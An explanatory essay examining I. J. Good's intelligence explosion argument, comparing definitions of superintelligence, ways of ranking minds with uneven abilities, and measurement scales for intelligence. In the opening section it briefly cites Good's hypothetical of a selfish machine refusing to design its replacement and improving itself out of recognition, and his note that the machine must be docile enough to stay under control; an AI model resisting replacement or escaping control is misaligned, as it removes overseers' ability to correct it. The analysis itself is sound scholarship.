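# What "more intelligent" means in intelligence explosion arguments, and whether a superior mind could build a greater one

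## Good's argument and its two comparisons

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence far above the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent successor. The argument for expecting this is that a machine superior to people in intellectual work would also be superior at designing machines, so it would build a machine superior to itself, which would do the same. How much this proves depends on what "superior" and "more intelligent" mean, and people who make the argument have meant different things by both.

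The best-known version of the argument comes from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He pointed out that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

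Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. (Definition)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Premise)
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. So it could design even better machines.
5. Those machines could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

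Good did not state step 3, but it is the safest of the five steps because it only applies a general claim to one case. The problems are in what the definition means and in the inferences from step 3 to step 4 and from step 4 to step 5.

Good had worded the argument differently before. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote only of a machine "good enough" to design "an even better machine", without comparing it to people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moving on to a human baby at many times the expense, and then, for a small percentage more, to "the baby Newton and better". Once people had schooled this machine and explained to it how they had built it, its task would be to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected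 science to explode at that point, developing far faster than it ever had. The 1962 wording matters because "economical" and "larger" do not mean "more intelligent". For example, a machine that does identical work at a tenth of the price is better for most purposes but not more intelligent.

Good was also less sure than "unquestionably" suggests. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons runs into problems of organisation, as firms and countries can, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he had moved to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which counts against his forecasting but doesn't affect the argument.

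Good addressed the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as in a science fiction story he had read. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. A successor is therefore any system that another system creates or turns itself into, and the argument has to cover both cases.

### What "far surpass" compares

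Read literally, Good's definition is extremely demanding. Take any person and any intellectual activity of that person, and the machine must do it far better. A machine that outdid every mathematician at proof and every grandmaster at chess would fail the test if one novelist still wrote better novels. Most people would find it odd to withhold the word "superior" from such a machine, and might say that it surpasses people overall. But "overall" requires some way of adding performance at proofs, chess and novels together, and Good gave none. (Whether superiority should mean winning on every task or having the higher total is a dispute in its own right.)

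Good also did not give a unit for "far". Step 3 would hold with any margin, however small. The margin matters when the argument is used to show that the gains would be large, since a machine that is only slightly better at design than people may design something only slightly better than they would have.

The phrase "any man" is also ambiguous. Good compared his machine with individuals, however clever, but AI systems are built by organisations in which many people work for years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considered whether a company or the scientific community might already count as a superintelligence. He ruled them out because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That is a reasonable use of the word, but organisations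 still design machines, and a new machine has to be better at it than they are.

### Better than whose machines?

"Even better machines" leaves open what the machines are better than. It could mean better than the machines people design, or better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. An explosion requires the second meaning, but step 3 supports only the first, because it establishes only that the machine is a better designer than people are.

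The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, connected the two comparisons. He reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the most intelligent machine they can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. In symbols, let *m* be the intelligence of the first machine, *h* that of the most intelligent machine people can design, and *d(m)* that of the most intelligent machine the first can design. Under these assumptions, *m* ≤ *h* and *d(m)* > *h*, so *d(m)* > *m*.

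This is valid and repairs step 4, provided the symbols keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose the best machine any single engineer could design would score 60 on some scale, and a company of thousands of engineers builds one that scores 100. The new machine is a far better designer than any individual and could, working alone, design a machine that scores 90. It satisfies Good's definition as far as design goes, but it cannot build a machine as good as itself, let alone a better one. The inequality fails because "people" meant a company in *m* ≤ *h* and an individual in *d(m)* > *h*. One could fairly reply that thousands of copies of the machine might work together, but then the group of copies, rather than the single machine, has to surpass people.

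The repair also works only once, because the second machine's designer was the first machine, and Good's definition compares machines only with people. Repeating the step requires assuming that the second machine is a better designer than the first. Chalmers calls a general version of this assumption the proportionality thesis (increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems) and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

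### Later definitions

The philosophers Bostrom and Chalmers both replaced Good's term. Bostrom used "superintelligence" in 1998 and reworded the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers usually quote the later wording. Chalmers instead used a scale with three levels.

| Term | Compared with | In what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1965) | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
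| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | the best human brains | practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | "much smarter" |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014) | human performance | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| AI (Chalmers, 2010) | an average human | a single measure of intelligence | at least equal |
| AI+ (Chalmers, 2010) | the most intelligent human | a single measure of intelligence | any amount |
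| AI++ (Chalmers, 2010) | the most intelligent human | a single measure of intelligence | at least as far as that human is above a mouse |

People often use these definitions interchangeably in conversation, but the differences between them matter to Good's argument. Because Good's definition says "all", it includes machine design. Bostrom's "practically every" and "virtually all" allow exceptions, and the design of intelligent machines could be one of them. That would be a strange exception, but anyone using Bostrom's wording has to argue against it, whereas Good's definition already rules it out.

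The link between intelligence and design ability is even weaker for AI+. A system can rank above every human on a single measure of intelligence and still be a mediocre engineer if the measure gives little weight to engineering. Chalmers acknowledges that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. He also acknowledges that AI+ and AI++ make sense only if intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. The mouse comparison illustrates a large gap vividly, but it assumes a scale on which the distance from mouse to human can be measured.

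### Speed

A machine can also surpass people by being faster. Computers were already faster when Good wrote, and he distinguished speed from intelligence. In the 1962 essay, he said that if the ceiling existed, machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of this work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

Chalmers makes this a rule, holding that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent and that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, instead distinguishes a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does but faster, from a "quality superintelligence", which carries out intellectual tasks humans cannot manage in practice. An exact simulation of an engineer's brain, running a thousand times faster than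 the original, would do a century of work in about five weeks. It could count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's terms, but for Chalmers it is exactly as intelligent as the engineer.

There is a separate explosion argument about speed, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and, in a compact form, to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory speed grows without limit within four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows without limit in the same period. Without that gain, the machines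 become unboundedly fast but no more intelligent than they were at the start. Chalmers adds that physics rules out infinite speed or intelligence, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

Speed matters to the design question because "the best machine people can design" means little without a deadline. The simulated engineer will easily out-design the original if each has one year, but with unlimited time they may produce equally good designs. In that case, the faster engineer's design would not be beyond human reach.

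### Training and design

The word "design" is also a problem, because engineers do not design current AI models the way they design a bridge. In a conventional program, a programmer decides on each instruction. According to The Star's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), engineers do not program the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT line by line.

Such a model is essentially a huge collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. A training program then gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later rounds the program scores whole answers and adjusts the numbers to favour the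 ones that score well. The engineers choose the arrangement of the network, the data, the scoring and the amount of computing, but they do not choose the numbers and cannot tell how the model works just by reading them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the strategies that emerge in training as inscrutable to the developers, who do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

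Good expected something like this. His first ultraintelligent machine was to contain a vast artificial neural net, and people would teach it much as they teach a child. His 1965 paper sketches a learning rule in which each artificial connection that contributes to a success has a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and each one that goes unused for long enough has a small chance of becoming one step weaker. In 2010, Chalmers doubted that writing a program from scratch would succeed in producing human-level AI, but he left open the possibility that machine learning would.

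Whether people designed the machine, so that *m* ≤ *h*, depends on what "design" means. If it means working out the mechanism from an understanding of it, a trained model may well be above the level of anything people can design, and a machine could beat every human at that kind of design and still be unable to design a machine at its own level. If it means producing a system by any method, including training, the inequality holds. But success at training depends heavily on chips, data and money, and even a talented machine may be unable to train anything without them. We therefore have to hold resources fixed when comparing human and machine designers, and when judging a successor after it is built. Good thought it fairly probable that if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built at all, twice the money would be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. Someone who gets a better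 machine by spending twice as much on the same method has shown that the method scales, but very little about design ability.

### An order of checks

An argument of Good's form can fail at several steps, and a failure at an early step makes the later ones hard even to state, so it helps to take them in order.

1. **What is compared?** Establish whether the machine is up against an average person, the best person in each field or a whole organisation, and on which tasks, with how much time and money.
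2. **On what scale?** "Far", "much" and "10% more intelligent" need a scale, and a claim that is true on one scale can be false on another.
3. **By what evidence?** A definition of superiority does not show that anything meets it. Somebody has to have measured the system against people, on tasks that bear on the claim.
4. **Does the step to a better successor follow?** Look for the place where "designs better than people do" becomes "designs something better than itself", and for the premise that licenses the change.
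5. **Does the step repeat?** One better successor is not an explosion. The successor must in turn be the better designer, and the gains must not shrink away over the generations.
6. **What has anyone observed?** AI systems already take part in building AI systems, so one can ask what they have produced, how much of the work people did, and whether the product surpassed the system that made it or only the work of human engineers.

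## What it means to be superior when abilities differ

Suppose that people and two AI systems take tests in four kinds of work: mathematical proof, programming, planning and persuasion. The best person at each scores 50. System A scores 90 for proof, 90 for programming, 55 for planning and 45 for persuasion. System B scores 60 for all four. (The example assumes that points on the four tests are comparable, which real tests rarely guarantee.)

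Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, so A doesn't qualify, but B does if 10 points counts as "far". This is odd because A is much better than anyone at two of the tasks and only slightly worse than the best person at one. Calling a machine "superior in general" requires choosing a rule for combining several comparisons into one, and the common rules give different results for A and B.

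| Rule | A and the best human | B and the best human | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance (better on every task) | A fails on persuasion | B dominates | neither dominates |
| Better on nearly all tasks | A ahead on 3 of 4 | B ahead on 4 of 4 | 2 tasks each |
| Weighted score, equal weights | 70 to 50 | 60 to 50 | A leads, 70 to 60 |
| Weighted score, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 58 to 50 | 60 to 50 | B leads, 60 to 58 |
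| Threshold of 50 in each domain | A fails | B passes | only B passes |

### Every task, or nearly every task

One system dominates another if it does better on every task compared. Checking this requires no weights or common scale, only knowing which did better on each task. B is ahead of the best human on all four tasks, so it has the higher weighted score whatever weights anyone chooses. A beats the best human under most weightings, but someone who cares almost only about persuasion will rank it lower.

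Dominance also answers a common objection. According to The New Atlantis's summary, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. On his site, The Technium, he writes that we have many metrics for different types of cognition but no single metric for all of them. He may be right about the metrics, but the conclusion doesn't follow. B is better than people on four separate dimensions, and we can see this without combining them. Kelly's premise supports only the weaker claim that some pairs of minds, such as A and B, can't be ranked until someone chooses how to combine their scores.

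The weakness of dominance is that a single task, however trivial, can block it. Adding tasks can break dominance but never create it, so the rule gets harder to satisfy as the list of tasks gets more complete.

The obvious way to relax this requirement is to ask for superiority on nearly all tasks. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends this with an example. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be hard to say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. This seems to me to describe correctly how people use the word "smarter".

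Counting tasks is difficult because the result depends on how we divide them, even when A's abilities stay the same. A beats the best human on three tasks out of four. If we split persuasion into ten tasks (persuading juries, customers, voters and so on), with A slightly behind on each, A wins only three out of thirteen. If we instead split proof into ten branches of mathematics, with A ahead in each, A wins twelve out of thirteen. The two thousand things in the sibling example might likewise be one skill counted two thousand times.

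Even if each machine in a series is better than its predecessor at nearly every task, the last machine may not be better than the first. Suppose three machines score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three tasks. The second beats the first on two tasks, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two. The same pattern with a hundred tasks gives a hundred machines, each of which beats the one before it on 99 tasks, yet the first beats the last on 99. Such circles cannot arise when machines are compared by dominance or by weighted scores.

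### Weighted scores and thresholds

A weighted score multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. It always gives an answer, and it lets a large advantage count for more than a small one. With equal weights, A gets 70 and B gets 60. With weights of 0.1 for proof, 0.1 for programming, 0.4 for planning and 0.4 for persuasion, A gets 9 + 9 + 22 + 18 = 58 and B still gets 60.

If proof and programming share a total weight of *w* equally, and planning and persuasion share the rest, A scores 50 + 40*w* and leads B whenever *w* is more than a quarter. A software company would probably set *w* above a quarter, and a political party might set it below. We can't determine which of them is right from the meaning of the word "intelligence".

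Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the best-known recent attempt at a weighted score in *A Definition of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Their score gives 10% each to ten domains: knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score in each domain along with the total.

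Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because an average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the scores in the *n* domains. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more. *p* = 0 stands for the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores and take the *n*th root), *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity only the lowest score counts. System A gets about 70, 67, 64 and 45 on these four versions, and B gets 60 on all of them, so A leads on the first three and B leads on the last.

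The choice of average matters much more for a very uneven system. By Fourati's figures, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 gets 58 by the ordinary average, 16 by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16 isn't very meaningful, because making that number a thousand times smaller would give 8. He prefers to average the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24, but that range is also a choice.

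How far strengths should make up for weaknesses depends partly on how far they do so in practice. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that get around their lack of long-term memory by keeping huge amounts of text in working memory. They consider this expensive and doubt it will work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Strengths can therefore make up for weaknesses only to a limited extent, which varies by task.

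A threshold rule avoids the question by requiring a minimum level in every domain. It suits someone who wants to know whether a machine could stand in for a person across a range of work, because a high score in proof can't make up for a failure in planning. But it discards most of the information in the scores. If the threshold is 50, A fails by five points on one task, and its scores of 90 count no more than scores of 51 would. If the threshold is 45, A and B both pass, and the rule ranks neither above the other. A threshold is therefore a poor basis for saying that one machine is more intelligent than another, or that a successor has improved on a system that has already passed.

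### The better builder of AI

None of these rules directly measures the ability to build AI. Suppose that ability is 50% programming, 30% proof and 20% planning. A then scores 45 + 27 + 11 = 83 as a builder, B scores 60 and the best human scores 50. A is the best builder of the three even though it doesn't dominate the human.

These weights favour A. If a builder is instead only as good as its weakest score on these three skills, A scores 55 and B scores 60, so B is the better builder, but A still beats the best human. A would lose to the human only if persuasion were essential too, for example to get somebody to pay for the computers. Even then, a person could do the persuading and leave the engineering to A.

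A machine can be better than people at building AI without being better at everything. Good's definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only superiority in design, so an argument for an intelligence explosion can start from that alone. Finding a task that people still do better does not refute such an argument unless the task matters for design.

### What "all endeavours" can mean

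No machine can be better than people at everything, because people already achieve the best possible result at some tasks. Many children can learn to play noughts and crosses without mistakes, for example, and even a perfect machine can only draw against them. The usual fix is to require only that the machine be at least as good as people at everything and better at some things, but this drops the claim that it *far* surpasses them in all activities.

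The list of tasks also has no natural end, because people can divide old tasks into smaller ones, as with persuasion above, and invent new ones. Some new tasks will favour whoever the inventor wants to win. For example, Mary will beat any machine at recalling what she privately thought on her tenth birthday. We could reject this test of intelligence as unfair, but then someone has to decide which tests are fair, and "all tasks" would mean only the tasks they approve.

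Including every possible problem and counting them all equally does not help us escape these choices. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem about methods that search for a good solution by trying one possibility after another, without repeating any. Averaged over every possible problem, all such methods perform equally well after the same number of tries, including a method that tries possibilities at random.

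For example, suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which either contains a coin or is empty, and the task is to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight possible arrangements. The searcher finds a coin in the first box opened in four of them, in the second box in two, and in the third box in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. These numbers are the same for every order of search. A cleverer searcher has no advantage because, when all arrangements count equally, a searcher who finds one box empty learns nothing about the others.

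If two methods have the same average, one can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others, so no method of this kind can dominate another over every possible problem. People can still be more intelligent than a random search, because the problems they face are not an even sample of all possible problems. The world has a great many patterns to discover, unlike most possible problems. If coins usually turn up in neighbouring boxes, for example, a searcher who notices this will beat one who does not. So "superior" should refer to some range of problems, such as those that arise in our world, and a machine could be superior to people over that whole range.

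### Whether general intelligence exists

All this would be much simpler if intelligence were a single quantity that different tests measure more or less well. There is some evidence for this in people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, underlies these correlations. Modern theory keeps *g* but adds more specific abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a hierarchy with *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten domains from this theory.

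Researchers find *g* by giving many people many tests, measuring how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and finding the weighted combination of results that accounts for the most variation. The weights come from the data, so researchers don't have to choose them directly, but they still depend on which tests the researchers included and whom they tested.

A strong general factor also does not show that one thing inside the head causes the correlations between tests. If there are *n* tests and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the strongest combination accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60%. This percentage is only another measure of how strongly the tests correlate. Chalmers reports that many researchers accept *g*, but he also cites Cosma Shalizi's 2007 argument that it is a statistical artefact.

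Several groups have looked for a similar factor in AI models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in test results, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% across 19 models and five tests. These figures seem to suggest that the models have something like *g*, perhaps even more clearly than people do.

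I don't think the correlations show that. In a school with pupils of all ages, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models also differ enormously in how much computing went into training them, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found a strong correlation between this amount and a variety of capabilities. A general factor could reflect the difference between small and large models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* offers another explanation, that many popular tests measure the same thing. The correlations also vary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost none (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although that figure may rest on only a handful of models.

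Even if *g* is real in people, it describes how people differ from one another. Most people who score 90 for proof may also be persuasive, but system A can score 90 without being persuasive. As Chalmers points out, correlations between abilities in humans need not hold in artificial systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will typically combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. On its account, general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and any reduction of this to a single number is arbitrary.

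Critics have used such doubts against the explosion argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad writes that Good's claim is most naturally read as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that also applies to machines. He names Jesse Prinz and Chris Nunn among those who have questioned this concept, but grants it for the sake of argument because his objections concern the speed of growth. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz complained that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little, since by the same reasoning the singularity (another name for the intelligence explosion) should already have happened.

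When Chalmers replied to his critics in 2012, he answered Prinz only on whether we live in a simulation whose creators might destroy us and whether ordinary disasters might stop us first. He came closest to the question of differing abilities in his reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure at least captures something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. He replied similarly to Nunn and two other critics, who thought that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. He argued that one can take "intelligence" to mean understanding and make the same argument, and that one can give an AI a body and a culture if it needs them.

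This is a good answer to the charge that the conclusion would be unimportant. It is less good as a defence of the argument's main step. A measure that gives 0.8 of the weight to planning and persuasion may capture what people care about, yet it ranks B above A, and A may be the better builder. The argument needs a quantity that helps its owner build machines with more of it, and people's interest in a quantity doesn't show that it has this property. (Chalmers has a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a capacity chosen to have it.)

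Late in 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, where machines easily beat people because a human brain lacks the memory to search through enough possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains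 and large AI models come close to this.

LeCun and Hassabis can both be right, because LeCun was talking about what people do well and Hassabis about what a system could learn to do without practical limits. But Hassabis's theoretical standard is too easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable, so we cannot use the standard to show that a person is more intelligent than the home computer, or that one machine is more intelligent than another.

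Hassabis's better point about chess was that people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the GreaterWrong website, gives a similar example. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. In this sense, a general intelligence can learn many kinds of work that nothing specifically prepared it for. This ability comes in degrees, and people clearly have much more of it than beavers do. But measuring it still means comparing many kinds of work, so we need one of the rules above whenever two systems are good at learning different things.

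LeCun's view that all intelligence is specialised does not refute the explosion argument. If he is right, designing AI is also a specialised ability, and a machine could be far better at it than people are. It would be harder to call such a machine "more intelligent" in general, but the argument about design doesn't depend on that description.

### Definitions now in use

These choices are often settled by a few words in current definitions, so small differences in wording matter. In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rank a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. A "Competent" system must at least match the median skilled adult, and a "Superhuman" one must outperform everyone. A general system has to do this on *most* cognitive tasks. System A is ahead of everyone on three tasks out of four, so it could count as superhuman under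 this definition despite its weakness at persuasion.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, set a stricter standard in a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A probably doesn't meet this standard, but B does if ten points is significant. The phrase "all humans" is ambiguous in the same way as Good's "any man".

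In the same month, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The comparison is with one well-educated person rather than the best person in each field. If such a person scores 30 on each of the four tasks, both A and B pass easily. At the top of the scale, the definition is a threshold rule, because a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks in all ten domains. The weights matter only for systems that fall short, and ability beyond full marks does not raise the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, praises this approach for specifying exactly whom machines are compared with. It adds that the choice of tests and weights is discretionary, even though the underlying psychological theory is independent of AI, and that anyone using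 such a score should disclose those choices.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two further terms from AGI. For superintelligence they use Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest". Their "Recursive AI" is an AI that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development without human input, and so create markedly more advanced AI systems. They note that it could arrive before or after AGI. This definition doesn't require the machine to surpass people at persuasion or most other things, so A might meet it and B might not. It is also the closest of these definitions to what Good's argument requires, because it includes the ability to build better machines directly, so that ability doesn't have to be inferred from general superiority.

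## How much more intelligent: scales and formal measures

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks to count and how to weight them, the scores might not show *how much* more intelligent one machine is than another. "Far", "twice" and "10% more" describe the size of a difference, but many scores give only a ranking.

### Order, differences and ratios

Positions in a race give only the order of the runners. The runner in second place could have finished a tenth of a second behind the winner and ten minutes ahead of the runner in third. Measurement theorists call this an ordinal scale, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

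On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 and 68 to 86). But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a zero that means "none", so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether we measure in metres or feet.

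An IQ score reflects a person's rank among people of the same age, not an amount of intelligence. Test makers assign numbers to the ranks so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The scale also can't measure how far a machine surpasses every human. The top scorer among eight billion people would get about 195, and we could say only that the machine belongs somewhere above that.

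Chalmers's version of the explosion argument uses all three kinds of scale. AI+ means a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so it requires only a ranking. AI++ is defined using the gap between that human and a mouse, so it requires differences that can be compared. The proportionality thesis requires ratios, because a proportionate increase is a percentage.

### The rescaling objection

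Suppose that each of five machines builds the next, and that they score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test. Here are the same machines on two other scales:

| Machine | Original score *x* | log₂ *x* | 1 − 1/*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0.9375 |

All three scales put the machines in the same order. On the original scale, intelligence doubles with every generation. On the logarithmic scale, it rises linearly, by one point each time. On the last scale, it levels off and never reaches 1. If the test only ranks the machines, none of these descriptions is more correct than the others.

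The proportionality thesis can also become false when the scale changes. On the original scale, a machine of intelligence *x* builds one of intelligence *d*(*x*) = 2*x*, so doubling a machine's score doubles its successor's score, as the thesis requires. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, *d*(*y*) = *y* + 1. Machine 3 scores 2 and machine 2 scores 1, but their successors score 3 and 2, a ratio of only 1.5.

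Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answers that we should consider only measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean, which is that there will be AI far above the human level.

This answer rules out some absurd scales, such as one that puts a mouse one point below a human and one ordinary colleague a thousand points below another. But to choose between the original and logarithmic scales, we need to know whether the gap between machines 4 and 5 is twice the gap between machines 3 and 4, or the same size. Few people have any intuition about that. Percentages are harder still, because they also require an intuition about where zero is.

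Chalmers first defines a significant improvement as a fixed difference in intelligence. He then suggests using a fixed ratio instead and requiring superintelligence to be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each machine scores 10% more than its maker, the 49th generation passes that mark. But he adds that 100 times the human score must deserve to be called superintelligence on the chosen measure, so the argument again depends on intuition.

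The formal version of his argument has a gap in the same place. By his definition, a number "measures" a capacity if it ranks systems in the right order. He mentions a stricter requirement, that the degrees correspond too, only as an option. But his premise about self-amplification compares ratios of these numbers. If any numbers in the right order will do, someone can choose them to get the ratios they want.

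The choice of scale can determine whether intelligence appears to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines chess programs that approach perfect play, which counts as an intelligence of 1. At time *t* the best program has intelligence *t*, so it scores 0.9 at time 0.9 and 0.99 at time 0.99. If we instead measure intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, these programs score 10 and 100, and the score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, even though the programs play the same chess. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at *t* + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at *t*.

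Chalmers's argument is partly protected against this trick because he requires the exploding capacity to bring with it another capacity that people care about, so that a large enough increase in the first produces any given level of the second. If people care about how close a program comes to perfect play, no score on the stretched scale will take the program past perfect play. Stretching the scale then makes no difference, and the question becomes how much of the valued capacity there is to gain.

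Whether growth accelerates also depends on how it is measured. Thorstad notes that growth rates usually refer to relative growth, where a change from 1 to 2 equals a change from 2 to 4, but sometimes to absolute growth, where it equals a change from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates in the absolute sense but not in the relative one. Hyperbolic growth, the most common model of an intelligence explosion, accelerates in both senses and goes to infinity at a definite date. Even its logarithm goes to infinity on that date, but on the scale 1 − 1/*x* the same growth rises only to 1.

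Some claims don't depend on the choice of scale. "Each machine builds a better one" is a claim about order, so it is true on all three scales in the table or on none. "The tenth machine can design in a week a chip that the whole industry could not design in ten years" uses no scale. Someone arguing that machines will far surpass people can avoid the rescaling objection by naming tasks and deadlines instead of multiples.

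### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Thorstad tests the idea of multiples of intelligence against transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He expects many readers to find this implausible, and asks anyone who claims it to say what notion of intelligence makes it true. He also asks them to explain why intelligence of that kind would bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines, and why a machine with a few hundred or thousand times the human amount would have the enormous powers people expect of it.

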